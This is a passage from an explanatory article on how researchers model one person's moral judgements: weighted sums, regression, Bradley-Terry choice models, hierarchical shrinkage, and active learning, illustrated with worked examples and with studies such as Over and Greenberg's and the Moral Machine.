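The lie scores 5 for dishonesty. If the speech goes badly because Sam didn't speak up, the harm to the friend is 8, so the expected harm is 8 times the chance of that happening. Dev assumes it's too late to rewrite the speech and puts the chance at 10%. Ella assumes the friend could have fixed the speech in an hour and puts the chance at 70%.

| | Chance | Expected harm | Verdict |
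|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 10% | 0.8 | 1.4 (not wrong) |
| Ella | 70% | 5.6 | 3.8 (wrong) |

Now suppose a researcher gives the case a single harm score of 3.2, halfway between the two, and fits the harm weight separately for each person. The weights that reproduce the verdicts are 0.125 for Dev and 0.875 for Ella, so Ella appears to care seven times as much about harm. In the next case, another lie also scores 5 for dishonesty, but the description makes clear that the harm is 4. Dev and Ella would both answer 3.0, while the model predicts 1.5 for Dev and 4.5 for Ella. With many cases, one-off differences like this would partly cancel out, but they would still make the weights less accurate.

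Some differences in people's assumptions vary with their politics, so they don't cancel out. Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026), in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, argue that everyone judges acts by how much they seem to harm someone vulnerable, but that people disagree about who is vulnerable. On this view, liberals and conservatives can disagree even if they share the same moral foundations. In twelve studies with more than 6,000 participants in total, according to the University at Buffalo (2026), liberals tended to divide the world into very vulnerable groups and hardly vulnerable ones, while conservatives saw people as more equally vulnerable. Womick and colleagues found that these assumptions usually explained the link between politics and moral judgement better than moral foundations did, and that changing the assumptions experimentally also changed people's moral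 evaluations.

Their main examples are political, such as immigration and policing, so it's unclear how much of this applies to quarrels between friends. An earlier version with eight studies, *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, acknowledges that all participants lived in the United States and that most samples were not nationally representative. Assumptions about vulnerability also aren't purely factual. Whether a wealthy manager can be a victim depends partly on what happens to managers and partly on what someone counts as mistreatment.

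For a machine model, it matters most whether a person's assumptions shift in the same way in every case. If Ella always saw twice as much harm as Dev did, doubling her weight on harm would account for the difference exactly, because 0.5 × 2x = 1.0 × x. But her verdicts could not show whether she cared more about harm or just saw more of it, however many the model had. The model would predict her verdicts well but might be wrong about the reason for them. If she saw more harm only when the victim was, say, a junior employee, the model would need separate weights for different kinds of victim, or harm scores that vary from person to person. Over and Greenberg's model includes harm to the vulnerable as a consideration, but it uses the same scores for everyone.

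Researchers could instead ask people what they assumed. If Dev and Ella each estimated the chance that the speech would go badly, the model could take those estimates as inputs and fit the same weights to both people. Adding facts to the description is less reliable, since readers may not accept them, and it may leave much of the disagreement in place. In Shafiei and colleagues' everyday dilemmas, three annotators agreed barely more often after reading a bad consequence of each option, which suggests that much of their disagreement was about values.

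### Background and personality

Researchers have found many links between people's backgrounds and the weights and assumptions behind their verdicts, but most are weak. If the links were strong enough, a machine could predict a person's verdicts from background alone.

Moral judgements vary with personality, according to an article in the online magazine Psyche co-written by the personality researcher Luke Smillie. Agreeable people tend to give more importance to care and fairness, and conscientious people to loyalty, authority and purity. People who are more open to new experience tend to give less importance to authority and purity. In a study of 20 dilemmas, some about life and death and others about matters such as keeping secrets, more open people were more willing to accept harmful means for a good end, while more agreeable people were less willing.

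Personality may also affect which facts people take into account. Smillie and his co-author had participants watch one person decide how much money to share with another. Participants judged the decision once without background, and again after learning how generous the recipient had been in an earlier round. More agreeable participants judged generous offers more favourably regardless of the earlier round, while more open participants took more account of it. A personal model could represent this difference with an extra weight on how a person's conduct compares with the treatment they received.

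Over compared participants' fitted weights with their politics, religion, personality and other characteristics. The strongest correlation he reports for conservatism is with the weight on Christian values (0.39). More conservative participants also tended to have lower weights on prejudice (−0.31) and emotional pain (−0.28). Most of the other correlations he reports are between 0.15 and 0.3 in size. For example, feminists tended to have higher weights on emotional pain (0.23), and people more open to experience tended to have lower weights on sanctity (−0.19). Income and gender had correlations below 0.15 with every weight.

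Over warns that many of these findings are exploratory and may include false positives. He concentrated on correlations of at least 0.15, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time in any single comparison. But he made many comparisons. Checking 20 characteristics against all 15 considerations and seven foundations, for example, would take 440 comparisons, and up to about four could pass by chance. Choosing the larger correlations also tends to exaggerate them, because a weak link is more likely to reach the threshold when chance makes it look stronger.

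Even the correlation of 0.39 is of little use for predicting one person. Squaring it gives 0.15, so politics accounts for about 15% of the variation in the weight on Christian values. Suppose that we know only that someone is more conservative than average, and guess that this weight is above average too. If both measures follow a bell curve, the chance of being right is:

½ + arcsin(0.39) / π ≈ 63%

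Tossing a coin would give 50%. For a correlation of 0.2, the figure is 56%.

Predicting a verdict is harder still, because the verdict also depends on other weights. Suppose the weight on Christian values correlates at 0.5 with ratings of a case, and politics affects those ratings only through this weight. Politics then correlates with the ratings at about 0.39 × 0.5, or 0.2. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average for Over and Greenberg's cases, knowing someone's politics reduces the typical error only from 1.2 points to about 1.18.

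Using several characteristics together would help, but the characteristics overlap. A conservative person is also more likely to be Christian and to attend church, so each additional fact adds less information than it would on its own.

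## How can a model be fitted to one person's answers?

A person's background predicts their verdicts poorly, so a personal model has to learn mostly from that person's own answers. Over and Greenberg's study is a good example for everyday cases. It comes from Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes free online tools for self-reflection, which published it without peer review. The method uses one person's ratings of the cases and a score for how strongly each consideration is present in each case. A regression then finds the weights that connect the scores to the ratings.

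### Scoring the cases

Over and Greenberg began with 38 candidate principles, such as dishonesty, illegality, physical pain and disrespect for authority. They wanted the list to cover every reason someone might give for calling an act wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 each scored all 323 cases from 0 to 10 on every principle, giving 12,274 scores per language model.

Each principle had its own prompt, with examples to set the scale. For abuse of power, a supervisor who denies an employee a promotion out of personal dislike scores 3. A politician who steers government contracts to a relative's company scores 7, and a chief executive who embezzles money and threatens the employees trying to expose it scores 10. Someone who poisons a neighbour's pet out of spite scores 0, because they have no authority over the neighbour. Without an example like this, the language models might have given high scores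 to anything cruel. All 38 scores would then have measured roughly the same thing, overall wrongness, and a regression could not have shown which consideration mattered to the person.

Over and Greenberg averaged the two language models' scores, but a human settled larger differences. A team of people then reviewed the table and found that only the impurity scores needed changes. This is somewhat reassuring, although reviewers may accept a plausible number they would not have chosen themselves.

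However, Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* describes a comparison in which ChatGPT's ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of 60 situations. One version of ChatGPT used only nine different scores and another used 16, while the human ratings took 57 different values. Language models may also overlook small details that people notice. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), researchers asked people and language models to rate someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. When the researchers changed the ending to "before buying food for their children", the average human rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, but GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81.

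Both studies asked for overall moral ratings, which are probably harder to get right than a narrow question with worked examples. But if a scorer misses a detail and gives two different cases the same scores, a personal model must predict the same rating for both, whatever its weights.

### Fitting the weights

Over and Greenberg fitted a separate linear regression to each participant's ratings, using the weighted sum from the first section. Suppose a man tells his elderly neighbour that his car has broken down, because he doesn't feel like driving her to the shops. In this invented case, the lie scores 7 for dishonesty and 2 for harm to the vulnerable, and the starting value is 0. If Ann has weights of 0.3 and 0.2, her predicted rating is:

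0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.5

If Ben has weights of 0.1 and 0.4, his is:

0.1 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.5

Fitting works in the other direction, from ratings to weights. Suppose we don't know Ann's weights, but she has rated this case 2.5 and another case, which scores 2 for dishonesty and 7 for harm, 2.0. Her weights must then satisfy two equations:

7w₁ + 2w₂ = 2.5
2w₁ + 7w₂ = 2.0

The only solution is 0.3 and 0.2. Now Ann rates a third case, which scores 5 on both considerations, at 3.1. Her weights predict 2.5, and no other pair of weights fits all three ratings exactly. Linear regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Here they are about 0.32 and 0.22, which predict ratings of 2.7, 2.2 and 2.7. One odd answer noticeably shifts weights fitted to three answers, but it usually matters much less among 130.

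After fitting a participant's regression, Over and Greenberg removed every principle with a weight of zero or less and fitted the rest again, repeating this until all the weights were positive. They argue that people may not care about a principle, but that only a cartoon villain would think better of an act because it caused more suffering. This is convincing for suffering. Excluding negative weights also helps when principles overlap. Most betrayals are both dishonest and disloyal, so a regression may give dishonesty too large a weight and disloyalty a negative one to compensate. The two errors would nearly cancel for a betrayal, but the model would judge a lie to a stranger too harshly.

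One drawback is that the model can't predict a rating below the starting value, whatever the case contains. In one case from the study, a parent tells a child that their pet ran away, to spare the child the harder truth that it died. The lie got an average rating of about 1, while taking credit for a colleague's idea got about 4. If the parent's kindness makes the lie more acceptable, the model can only reflect this through lower scores for the case. Those scores are the same for everyone, so the model has no separate weight for how much a particular person thinks kindness excuses a lie.

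The procedure may also exaggerate how selective people are. In the final version with 15 principles, more than half of the participants had positive weights on eight or fewer, and nobody had more than 13. Over and Greenberg take this as a sign that people often rely on fundamentally different principles. But if someone cares only a little about a principle, the error in estimating its weight can easily be larger than the weight. The estimate will then be negative almost half the time, and when it is, the procedure removes the principle. Someone who cared slightly about all 15 would probably end up with several zeros. A principle removed early also can't return, even if removing an overlapping one later would have made its weight positive.

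### From 38 principles to 15

Fitting 38 weights to about 130 ratings leaves fewer than four ratings per weight, so the model is likely to overfit, meaning that it fits accidents in the ratings as if they were opinions. Over and Greenberg therefore shortened the list. They removed the Golden Rule as too vague, because people differ in how they want to be treated. They removed the Kantian rule against treating people merely as a means because it didn't improve the predictions, and physical pain because it helped predict very few people's ratings. People may still care about pain, since it probably overlaps with other principles, such as harm to the vulnerable.

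The remaining 15 are abuse of power, authority, Christianity, dishonesty, emotional pain, harm to the vulnerable, impurity, inequality, loyalty, prejudice, property rights, social contract, social taboos, unfairness and utilitarianism. Over and Greenberg say that using all 38 would have made the predictions slightly more accurate, but they preferred a simpler model that was less prone to overfitting.

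The public tool asks for at least 45 ratings, and Clearer Thinking lists it as taking 15 minutes. With 15 weights to estimate, that is only three ratings per weight. Even if a user answered completely at random, an ordinary regression would appear to explain some of the variation in the answers it was fitted to. With k considerations and n ratings, the average R² from chance alone is:

k / (n − 1)

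This is 0.12 for 15 considerations and 130 ratings, but 0.34 for 45 ratings. Removing negative weights would reduce both figures by about half if the considerations didn't overlap. The tool also shows users how "compressible" their judgements are, meaning how well the 15 dimensions capture their answers. If it calculates this from the same answers it used for fitting, part of a good score will be luck.

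The choice of cases also matters, because answers about sexist jokes, for example, are little help in predicting how strongly someone feels about property rights. Downes (2025), a blogger who tried the tool, complained that its questions were almost entirely about gender relations and diversity, though other users may have had a different mix.

### How accurate are the models?

The median R² of 0.47 and the mean of 0.38 are for the final 15 dimensions. Both figures probably come from held-out cases. Over and Greenberg don't say so outright, but they describe the dimensions as useful for predicting judgements of cases left out of the fitting. If the figures came from the ratings used for fitting, chance would account for a small part of them.

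A few very low scores could explain why the mean is below the median. For example, if nine in ten participants had an R² of 0.47, the remaining tenth would need to average −0.43 to bring the mean down to 0.38. A regression with a starting value can't have a negative R² on the ratings it was fitted to, so negative scores would confirm that Over and Greenberg calculated R² on held-out cases. But the same mean and median are possible without any negative scores, for example with half of the participants averaging 0.55 and the other half 0.21.

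In either case, the models predicted some people poorly. These participants may have cared about something missing from the list, combined the considerations differently, or answered inconsistently. A low R² can result from any of these, or from a narrow range of ratings. If someone rates nearly every case between 3 and 4, an average error of half a point is large compared with the variation in their ratings.

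Over and Greenberg chose the 15 dimensions partly for their predictive accuracy, then calculated the final R² for the same 359 participants. This makes the method look more accurate than it is, because a dimension that helped by luck was more likely to stay on the list. The effect is probably small, since they used about 47,000 ratings to choose a single list for all participants.

The shared set of cases may be a bigger problem. If the language models gave a case too low a score for dishonesty, another principle might happen to make up for the mistake. That principle would improve the predictions for everyone who rated the case, but it might be useless for new cases. In a stricter test, researchers would choose the dimensions using some participants and cases, then measure accuracy on other participants and other cases.

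Even if the R² of 0.47 had no flaws, it would not show that personalising helped, because Over and Greenberg report no comparison with the crowd average. The invented weights for Ann and Ben show that one person's weights can predict another person's answers well.

| Dishonesty score | Harm score | Ann's rating | Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 8 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
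| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Ben's weight on dishonesty is a third of Ann's, and his weight on harm is twice hers. They disagree about which of the first two cases is worse. Yet Ben's weights predict Ann's ratings with an R² of 0.74, because both consider the third case very bad and the fourth almost harmless.

Over and Greenberg could check how much the personal weights matter by predicting each participant's held-out ratings with weights fitted to somebody else. If accuracy barely fell, the models would have learned mainly what the participants had in common. The ratings of the eaten dog suggest that the weights capture some personal differences. But that is only one case, and Over and Greenberg picked it because it was so divisive, so it doesn't show how much personal weights improve predictions in general.

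### Choices between two options

Many researchers ask people to choose between two options instead of rating one act. The usual model gives each option a score, which is the weighted sum of its considerations, and predicts the choice from the difference between the scores:

log(P(A) / P(B)) = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

P(A) is the probability that the person chooses A, and a₁ and b₁ are the amounts of the first consideration in A and B. The left side is the log-odds of choosing A, using the natural logarithm. If the right side adds up to z, then:

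P(A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When the two options score equally, z is 0 and the probability is 50%.

Suppose Lena has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and her grandfather, who lives alone and is feeling low, then asks her to visit that day. Helping the friend scores 8 for keeping promises and 2 for caring for the vulnerable, and visiting her grandfather scores 2 and 7. Ann's weights for these two considerations are 0.3 and 0.2, so her log-odds in favour of helping the friend are 0.3 × 6 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.8, a probability of 69%. Ben's weights are 0.1 and 0.4, so his log-odds are −1.4, a probability of 20%.

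This is a version of the Bradley-Terry model, named after a 1952 paper. In its basic form, the model gives each option one score and uses the scores to compare two options at a time. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) illustrates this with three imaginary patients waiting for a kidney, with scores of 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40. The first patient would be chosen over the second with a probability of 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.57), or 64%, and over the third with a probability of 71%. A model that calculates the scores from considerations can also predict choices between options the person has never seen.

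*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) brings together several justifications for the formula. One is that a person's sense of how good each option is varies randomly from moment to moment, and the person picks whichever seems better at the time. A particular kind of random variation leads to exactly this formula, and variation that follows a bell curve leads to a similar one.

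Researchers fit the model by looking for the weights that make the person's actual choices most probable. The weights above give a 69% probability that Ann will say Lena should help her friend, and a 31% probability that she will say Lena should visit her grandfather. If Ann says Lena should visit him, the fitting procedure will tend to adjust the weights to make that answer more probable.

The size of the weights depends partly on how consistently a person answers. Doubling both of Ann's weights would leave their ratio unchanged, but raise the probability that she favours the friend from 69% to 83%. So larger weights may mean that someone cares more about both considerations, or just that their choices are more predictable. If a weighted sum could match every one of a person's choices, larger weights would always fit better, so no set of weights would fit best. Researchers can prevent this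 by adding a penalty for large weights.

Because the starting value cancels when we subtract one option's score from the other's, Ann's choice doesn't show whether she thinks it would be wrong of Lena to let her friend down, or merely second best. A rating of each option would. A choice also has only two answers, while a slider has many, so researchers usually need more choices than ratings to estimate the weights equally well.

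On the other hand, differences in how people use a scale don't affect choices. The constant one-point gap between Cara's ratings and Ann's, for example, has no effect when each picks the worse of two acts.

A forced choice can also hide indecision. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two reasons for it. A person may have strong reasons on both sides, as when deciding whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or 1,000 strangers, or no reason to prefer either, as when the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. In both cases the usual model could only give the two options similar scores. In simulations, they found that letting people report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Rating each option separately might also help, since a person could rate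 both options 4 in a painful dilemma and both 0 in a trivial one.

Flanigan and Si also point out that some moral principles apply to a whole pattern of decisions. Suppose a father wants to treat his two daughters equally, and both have a football match on Saturday. Which match he should attend depends on whose match he went to last week. If researchers only ask about Saturday, they can't tell from his answer that he cares about equal treatment. Ratings of single cases have the same problem.

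The best accuracy figures for models of individual choices come from life-and-death cases. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) used data from two studies, with 15 and 40 participants, who repeatedly chose which of two patients should get a kidney. The paper fitted a model to 70% of each participant's choices and tested it on the rest, repeating this 20 times with different splits. Logistic regression, which uses the formula above, predicted 90% of the held-out choices in the first study and 89% in the second.

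These percentages can't be compared with an R² of 0.47. To get a choice right, a model only has to put two options in the right order, while R² depends on how close each predicted rating is to the person's actual rating. The kidney cases were also simpler, because each description stated the values of the patient's four or five features, such as the number of dependents or the years of life expected from the transplant. In everyday cases, someone has to judge features such as how dishonest an act is before a model can use them. Cousins and colleagues compared personal models only with one another, so their results, like Over and Greenberg's, don't show how much better a personal model is than a crowd model.

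### What weighted sums miss

In a weighted sum, each extra unit of a consideration counts as much as the one before, and how much one consideration counts doesn't depend on the others. People often don't reason like this. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers interviewed 20 people about how kidneys should be allocated. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Several ignored small differences even in features they considered important, and some wanted to use certain features only to break ties.

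Everyday judgements probably contain thresholds too. Arriving ten minutes late for a friend's wedding may be no worse than arriving five minutes late if both guests are seated before the ceremony starts, but arriving after it has ended is much worse. A model with one weight for lateness can't represent this jump, because it counts every minute the same. Researchers can fix this by letting the effect of lateness rise in steps. The model would still add up the effects of separate considerations, but those effects would no longer have to be linear.

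Steps don't help when one consideration changes how much another matters. Suppose Lena is on the way to lunch with a friend when she passes a cyclist who has fallen and needs help. Someone judges her as follows in four versions of the story.

| | No injured cyclist | Injured cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Lena keeps her lunch date | 0 | 4 |
| Lena breaks her lunch date | 3 | 0 |

If the model has one effect for breaking the promise and one for the injured cyclist, its best predictions are 1.75, 2.25, 1.25 and 1.75 (reading across the rows), and each is wrong by 1.75 points. Breaking the promise makes the first story worse and the second one better, so no single effect can be right for both.

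Over and Greenberg's method may avoid part of this problem, because the language models read the whole case before scoring it. They might give a low score for disloyalty when Lena misses lunch to help the cyclist, so the sum would work. But the method uses the same scores for everyone, so this only helps with interactions that people agree on. If Ann thinks an injured stranger excuses a broken promise and Ben doesn't, the method can only represent their disagreement as a difference in how much they care about loyalty in general.

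Absolute rules are also hard to represent. Suppose someone thinks any lie is worse than any honest act, however much harm the honest act does. A lie that scores 1 for dishonesty and 0 for everything else would then need a higher predicted rating than an honest act that scores 10 on all 14 other considerations. If those 14 have equal weights, the weight on dishonesty must be more than 140 times as large as each of them. The dishonesty weight also can't exceed 0.5, or the worst lies would be rated above 5. All 14 other considerations together could then add less than half a point, so the model would rate a harmless honest act almost the same as a terrible one.

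Models of choices don't have this ceiling, so they can approximate an absolute rule with one very large weight. But the person's answers would reveal the rule only if some questions asked whether to tell a trivial lie to prevent serious harm. In ordinary cases, someone who would never lie and someone who strongly dislikes lying may give the same answers.

Cousins and colleagues tried to capture more of how people decide. Their model first learns how a person transforms each feature, for example by turning the number of dependents into "none" or "some", and these transformations can depend on another feature. It then adds up the results to predict the choice. In the model fitted to one participant in the first kidney study, extra years of life mattered only when a patient had no dependents, and the difference between no dependents and one mattered much more than that between one and two. The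 model predicted 78% of this participant's held-out choices, compared with 76% for logistic regression.

On average, the two-stage model and logistic regression were both 90% accurate in the first study, and the two-stage model was slightly more accurate in the second (90% compared with 89%). The gap was larger, 89% compared with 85%, for five simulated decision-makers that Cousins and colleagues programmed to use shortcuts such as thresholds. Some real participants may have made decisions in a way that was closer to a weighted sum than the interviews suggest. But a weighted sum can also predict a choice correctly without matching how the person made it. If one patient has three dependents and the other has none, a model that counts dependents makes the same prediction as one that only checks whether a patient has any. Their predictions differ when one patient has one dependent and the other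 has three.

More flexible models also need more answers. Fifteen considerations form 105 pairs, so a model with a separate interaction for each pair would have 121 numbers to estimate, including the 15 weights and the starting value. A participant in Over and Greenberg's study gave only about 130 ratings, and a user of the public tool may give 45.

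## How do other people's answers help a model learn one person?

A personal model usually has many weights and few answers to estimate them from. Clearer Thinking's public tool fits 15 weights to as few as 45 ratings, and people who judge cases online for fun often leave fewer verdicts. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) uses posts from "Am I the Asshole?" with 212,000 verdicts from 13,000 people, or about 16 each. Around 70% of these verdicts cleared the post's writer, so the average person blamed someone only about five times, which is very little evidence about what leads them to blame people.

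A model can start from other people's answers. If thousands of people have judged similar cases, their answers show how common different weights are, which helps in deciding how seriously to take a few surprising answers from one person.

### Pulling an estimate towards the group

Suppose Mia's first few ratings suggest a weight of 0.8 on dishonesty, while the average in her group is 0.2. Mia may really be that strict, or her ratings may have been harsh by accident. A hierarchical model treats each person's weight as a draw from a distribution for the whole group, often a bell curve, and combines the two pieces of information:

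combined weight = group mean + s × (own estimate − group mean)

s = group variance / (group variance + error variance)

The group variance measures how much people's true weights differ. The error variance measures how far an estimate based on this many answers tends to miss the true weight. If the group variance is 0.03 and the error variance is 0.09, then s is 0.03 / 0.12 = 0.25, and Mia's combined weight is 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.35. Error variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers, so with about nine times as many answers from Mia, it should fall to about 0.01. Then s rises to 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75, and if her own answers still point to 0.8, her combined weight is 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.65.

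Statisticians call this pull towards the group *shrinkage*. For someone who has answered nothing, the combined weight is the group mean, so the model starts as a model of the group and becomes more personal with each answer.

Researchers have to estimate the group mean and variance from everyone's answers. The individual estimates vary more than people really do, because each estimate contains error. In the example with few answers, the individual estimates would have a variance of 0.12, of which only 0.03 reflects real differences between people. A hierarchical Bayesian model accounts for this error by estimating the group's distribution and each person's weights together. "Bayesian" means the model starts with a probability for each possible set of weights and updates these probabilities as answers come in.

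The table shows the average squared error in the weight, across everyone in the group, for three ways of estimating it.

| | Few answers | More answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean for everyone | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Each person's own answers only | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Combined weight | 0.0225 | 0.0075 |

With few answers per person, giving everyone the group mean would work better on average than relying only on each person's own answers. In both columns, a weighted combination of the two works better than either alone.

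A model can also learn from the group's answers which weights tend to go together. If people who care a lot about loyalty usually care a lot about honesty too, Mia's verdict on a disloyal act helps the model estimate how much weight she gives to dishonesty, even if nobody in the case lied.

### The cost for unusual people

Shrinkage reduces the average error, but it makes the model worse for some people. If Mia's true weight is 0.8, the combined weight based on few answers will average 0.35. Her expected squared error is about 0.21, compared with 0.09 using only her own answers. The model can't avoid this, because a few harsh answers from someone unusually strict look the same as a few accidentally harsh answers from someone ordinary.

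With these numbers, shrinkage increases the expected error for anyone whose true weight is more than about 0.39 from the group mean. If the weights follow a bell curve, that is only one person in 40. But in a model with 15 considerations, about a third of people would be that far from the mean on at least one of them (1 − 0.975¹⁵ ≈ 32%), if the weights were independent and all had the same variances as this one.

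The errors also skew toward the majority, making unusual people look more typical than they are. This is a problem for a personal model because the people who disagree most with the majority have the most to gain from one, but the model needs the most answers from them before it describes them well.

The weights in a group may not follow a bell curve. Suppose half of the members give a consideration no weight and the other half give it a weight of 0.4. The mean is 0.2, so the model will pull its estimate for each person towards a weight that nobody has. It would do better to treat them as two groups and use each person's answers to work out which one they probably belong to.

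Researchers could also use other information about a person to choose a more suitable group. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) describes earlier research which found that the forums where Reddit users had posted helped to predict their verdicts. The gain is probably modest. In Over's data, politics explains 15% of the variation in the weight on Christian values, but even there, knowing a person's politics would only reduce a group variance of 0.03 to about 0.026.

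### The Moral Machine model

An early test of hierarchical models on moral choices used life-and-death cases from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors which of two groups of people or animals a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. By October 2017 the site had collected over 30 million answers from more than 3 million people. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) described each option by 18 features, such as how many of the characters were old, female or doctors, and gave each respondent a weight for every feature. They drew on Kleiman-Weiner's (2017) theory that people use hierarchical inference to learn, from a few noisy observations, how others weigh moral principles.

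Kim and colleagues selected 10,000 respondents who had each judged at least 13 dilemmas. They drew samples of 4 to 128 of these people, fitted the model to each person's first eight judgements, and tested it on the other five. Eight choices between two options can form only 256 patterns, so on their own they provide very little information about 18 separate weights.

The most useful benchmarks were a crowd model, which uses one set of weights for everybody, and an individual model, which fitted each person's weights using only that person's answers. Kim and colleagues report that the hierarchical model was more accurate than both. Its accuracy also rose as the number of respondents grew, while the individual model's accuracy stayed the same because it doesn't use other people's answers. Kim and colleagues plotted the accuracies but did not state how large the gains were.

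Over and Greenberg's study lacks a comparison with shared weights like this one. This comparison suggests that individual weights can improve predictions after only eight answers, at least when every case is a variation on the same dilemma. Everyday cases vary much more, so eight answers would probably leave many considerations untested.

*Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (2020) compared a hierarchical model with a neural network on simulated Moral Machine respondents. The simulation gave each respondent a set of weights and generated answers to 13 dilemmas with the formula Kim and colleagues used. In one population the weights followed a bell curve, and in five others they were skewed to varying degrees. The hierarchical model was given the true mean and variance of the weights but assumed a bell curve for every population.

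When the weights were skewed, the neural network predicted choices more accurately than the hierarchical model, even though the network was only a crowd model. The researchers had tried adjusting it to each respondent's eight answers, but dropped this step because it made no significant difference. So a good crowd model can beat a personal model that makes the wrong assumption about the group. In every population, however, the hierarchical model beat a model with no information about the group, so even a somewhat inaccurate bell curve was better than no information. The respondents were simulated, so the results don't show how skewed real people's weights are. The researchers expect personal answers to matter more in populations whose members differ more from one another.

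### Sharing a language model

Moral Machine dilemmas come with a list of features, but everyday cases are usually just text. A model can also use other people's answers to learn which parts of a text generally matter for moral judgements. It then only has to learn how one person differs from that general pattern, using that person's own answers.

In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) trained BERT, a language model much smaller and older than those behind today's chatbots, on labels from 23 trained annotators. They added a layer with separate settings for each annotator. The annotators had labelled moral values in 35,108 tweets rather than judging cases. For each of the five moral foundations, they marked whether a tweet expressed the virtue (such as care), the vice (such as harm) or neither.

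In the simple version, the layer shifts the scores of the three labels by a fixed amount for each annotator. If someone labels tweets as harmful more often than others do, the model becomes more likely to predict that label for them, whatever the tweet. In the full version, BERT condenses each tweet into 256 numbers, and the layer applies separate weights to those numbers for each annotator. The model can then predict that two annotators will disagree about some kinds of tweet and agree about others.

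Ren and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines how many of the correct labels a model finds with how many of its own labels are correct. They averaged the scores so that rare labels counted as much as common ones. On tweets the model had not seen, the average was 62.6 without the extra layer, 66.8 with the simple version and 72.8 with the full one. The simple version resembles the person effect from the earlier decomposition of ratings, because it captures only an annotator's general tendencies. Replacing its learned shifts with a count of how often each annotator used each label worked about as well. The full version brought a further, larger gain, which suggests that the annotators also differed consistently about particular kinds of tweet. That is closer to person-by-case disagreement. The full version helped most with purity, raising the score from 56.3 to 72.9, and least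 with fairness, raising it from 69.7 to 74.9.

These gains required far more data than most people would provide, with each annotator labelling more than 5,000 tweets on average. The personal settings may also transfer poorly to new topics. When Ren and colleagues averaged the model's predictions for all 23 annotators to predict each tweet's consensus label, the full version did much worse than BERT trained directly on consensus labels. They attribute this partly to the model having to predict an annotator's labels for tweets unlike any that annotator had labelled.

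*When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?*, a 2026 conference paper by Deng, Wang and colleagues, reports a more direct test on everyday cases. They asked 200 people to answer yes or no to 300 everyday dilemmas each, including ten with obvious answers to check attention. They first trained BERT on the answers of 120 participants to make a crowd model. They then made a copy for each individual and trained it further on about 200 of that person's answers, mixed with a smaller share of the group's. Like shrinkage, mixing in the group's answers stops the copy from drifting too far on limited evidence.

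The crowd model predicted 60.2% of individuals' held-out answers and the personal models predicted 63.4%, though Deng and colleagues elsewhere give the average gain as 2 percentage points. Either way, 200 answers per person improved predictions only slightly. The personal models did better than the crowd model on the dilemmas that divided participants most, but slightly worse on the others. This makes sense because where most people agree, an apparent personal difference is more likely to be due to chance. Both kinds of model were only modestly better than a coin toss. A language model that understood the dilemmas better might also benefit more from personal answers.

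When Deng and colleagues grouped participants by the weights in their personal models, they found two main clusters. Participants in one put more weight on loyalty, and those in the other put more on who was responsible. If these clusters are real, a single group mean would be a poor starting point for modelling a person in either.

### Choosing which cases to ask about

Since answers are scarce, it helps to ask about cases that people with different weights would probably answer differently. Suppose a new user has either Ann's weights or Ben's from the previous section, with equal probability. We ask whether Lena should keep her promise to help a friend move house or visit her lonely grandfather. Ann's weights give a 69% probability of choosing the friend, and Ben's give 20%. If the user chooses the friend, the probability that they have Ann's weights rises from 50% to 78%, which is 0.69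 / (0.69 + 0.20). If both sets of weights had given 69%, the probability would have stayed at 50%.

*Active learning* applies this idea after every answer. The program works out which weights are still plausible, then picks a question for which they predict clearly different answers. Other people's answers can supply the initial range of plausible weights, so even the first question is about something people differ on.

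Deng and colleagues similarly used their personal models to find dilemmas that would divide two particular people. They chose dilemmas on which the two people's models predicted opposite answers, then asked both people to answer them. The pairs disagreed on 43% of these dilemmas, compared with 37% when a language model without this training chose the dilemmas. In 77% of the disagreements, each person gave the answer their own model had predicted, compared with 48% for the untrained model.

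The 77% excludes the 57% of dilemmas on which the pair agreed. Since the models had predicted opposite answers, exactly one of them was wrong on each of those. Across all the dilemmas, the models were right about 62% of the time, in line with their accuracy on other dilemmas. Deng and colleagues describe the experiment as manipulating people's moral choices, but it is more accurate to say that it changed which questions people saw. There is no evidence that anyone changed their answer to a given dilemma.

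Active learning can also go wrong, because the program bases later questions on earlier answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated people who made at most 50 choices between cases with 3 to 15 features. It compared two active learning methods with random questions.

The results depended on why the simulated people's answers were unreliable. Some had fixed weights but answered unpredictably when two options were almost equally good. The better of the two methods still learned faster than asking random questions, even when this noise was large. For others, the weights varied from one question to the next, as if Mia cared more about honesty on some occasions than on others. In most of these simulations, active learning was no better than asking random questions.

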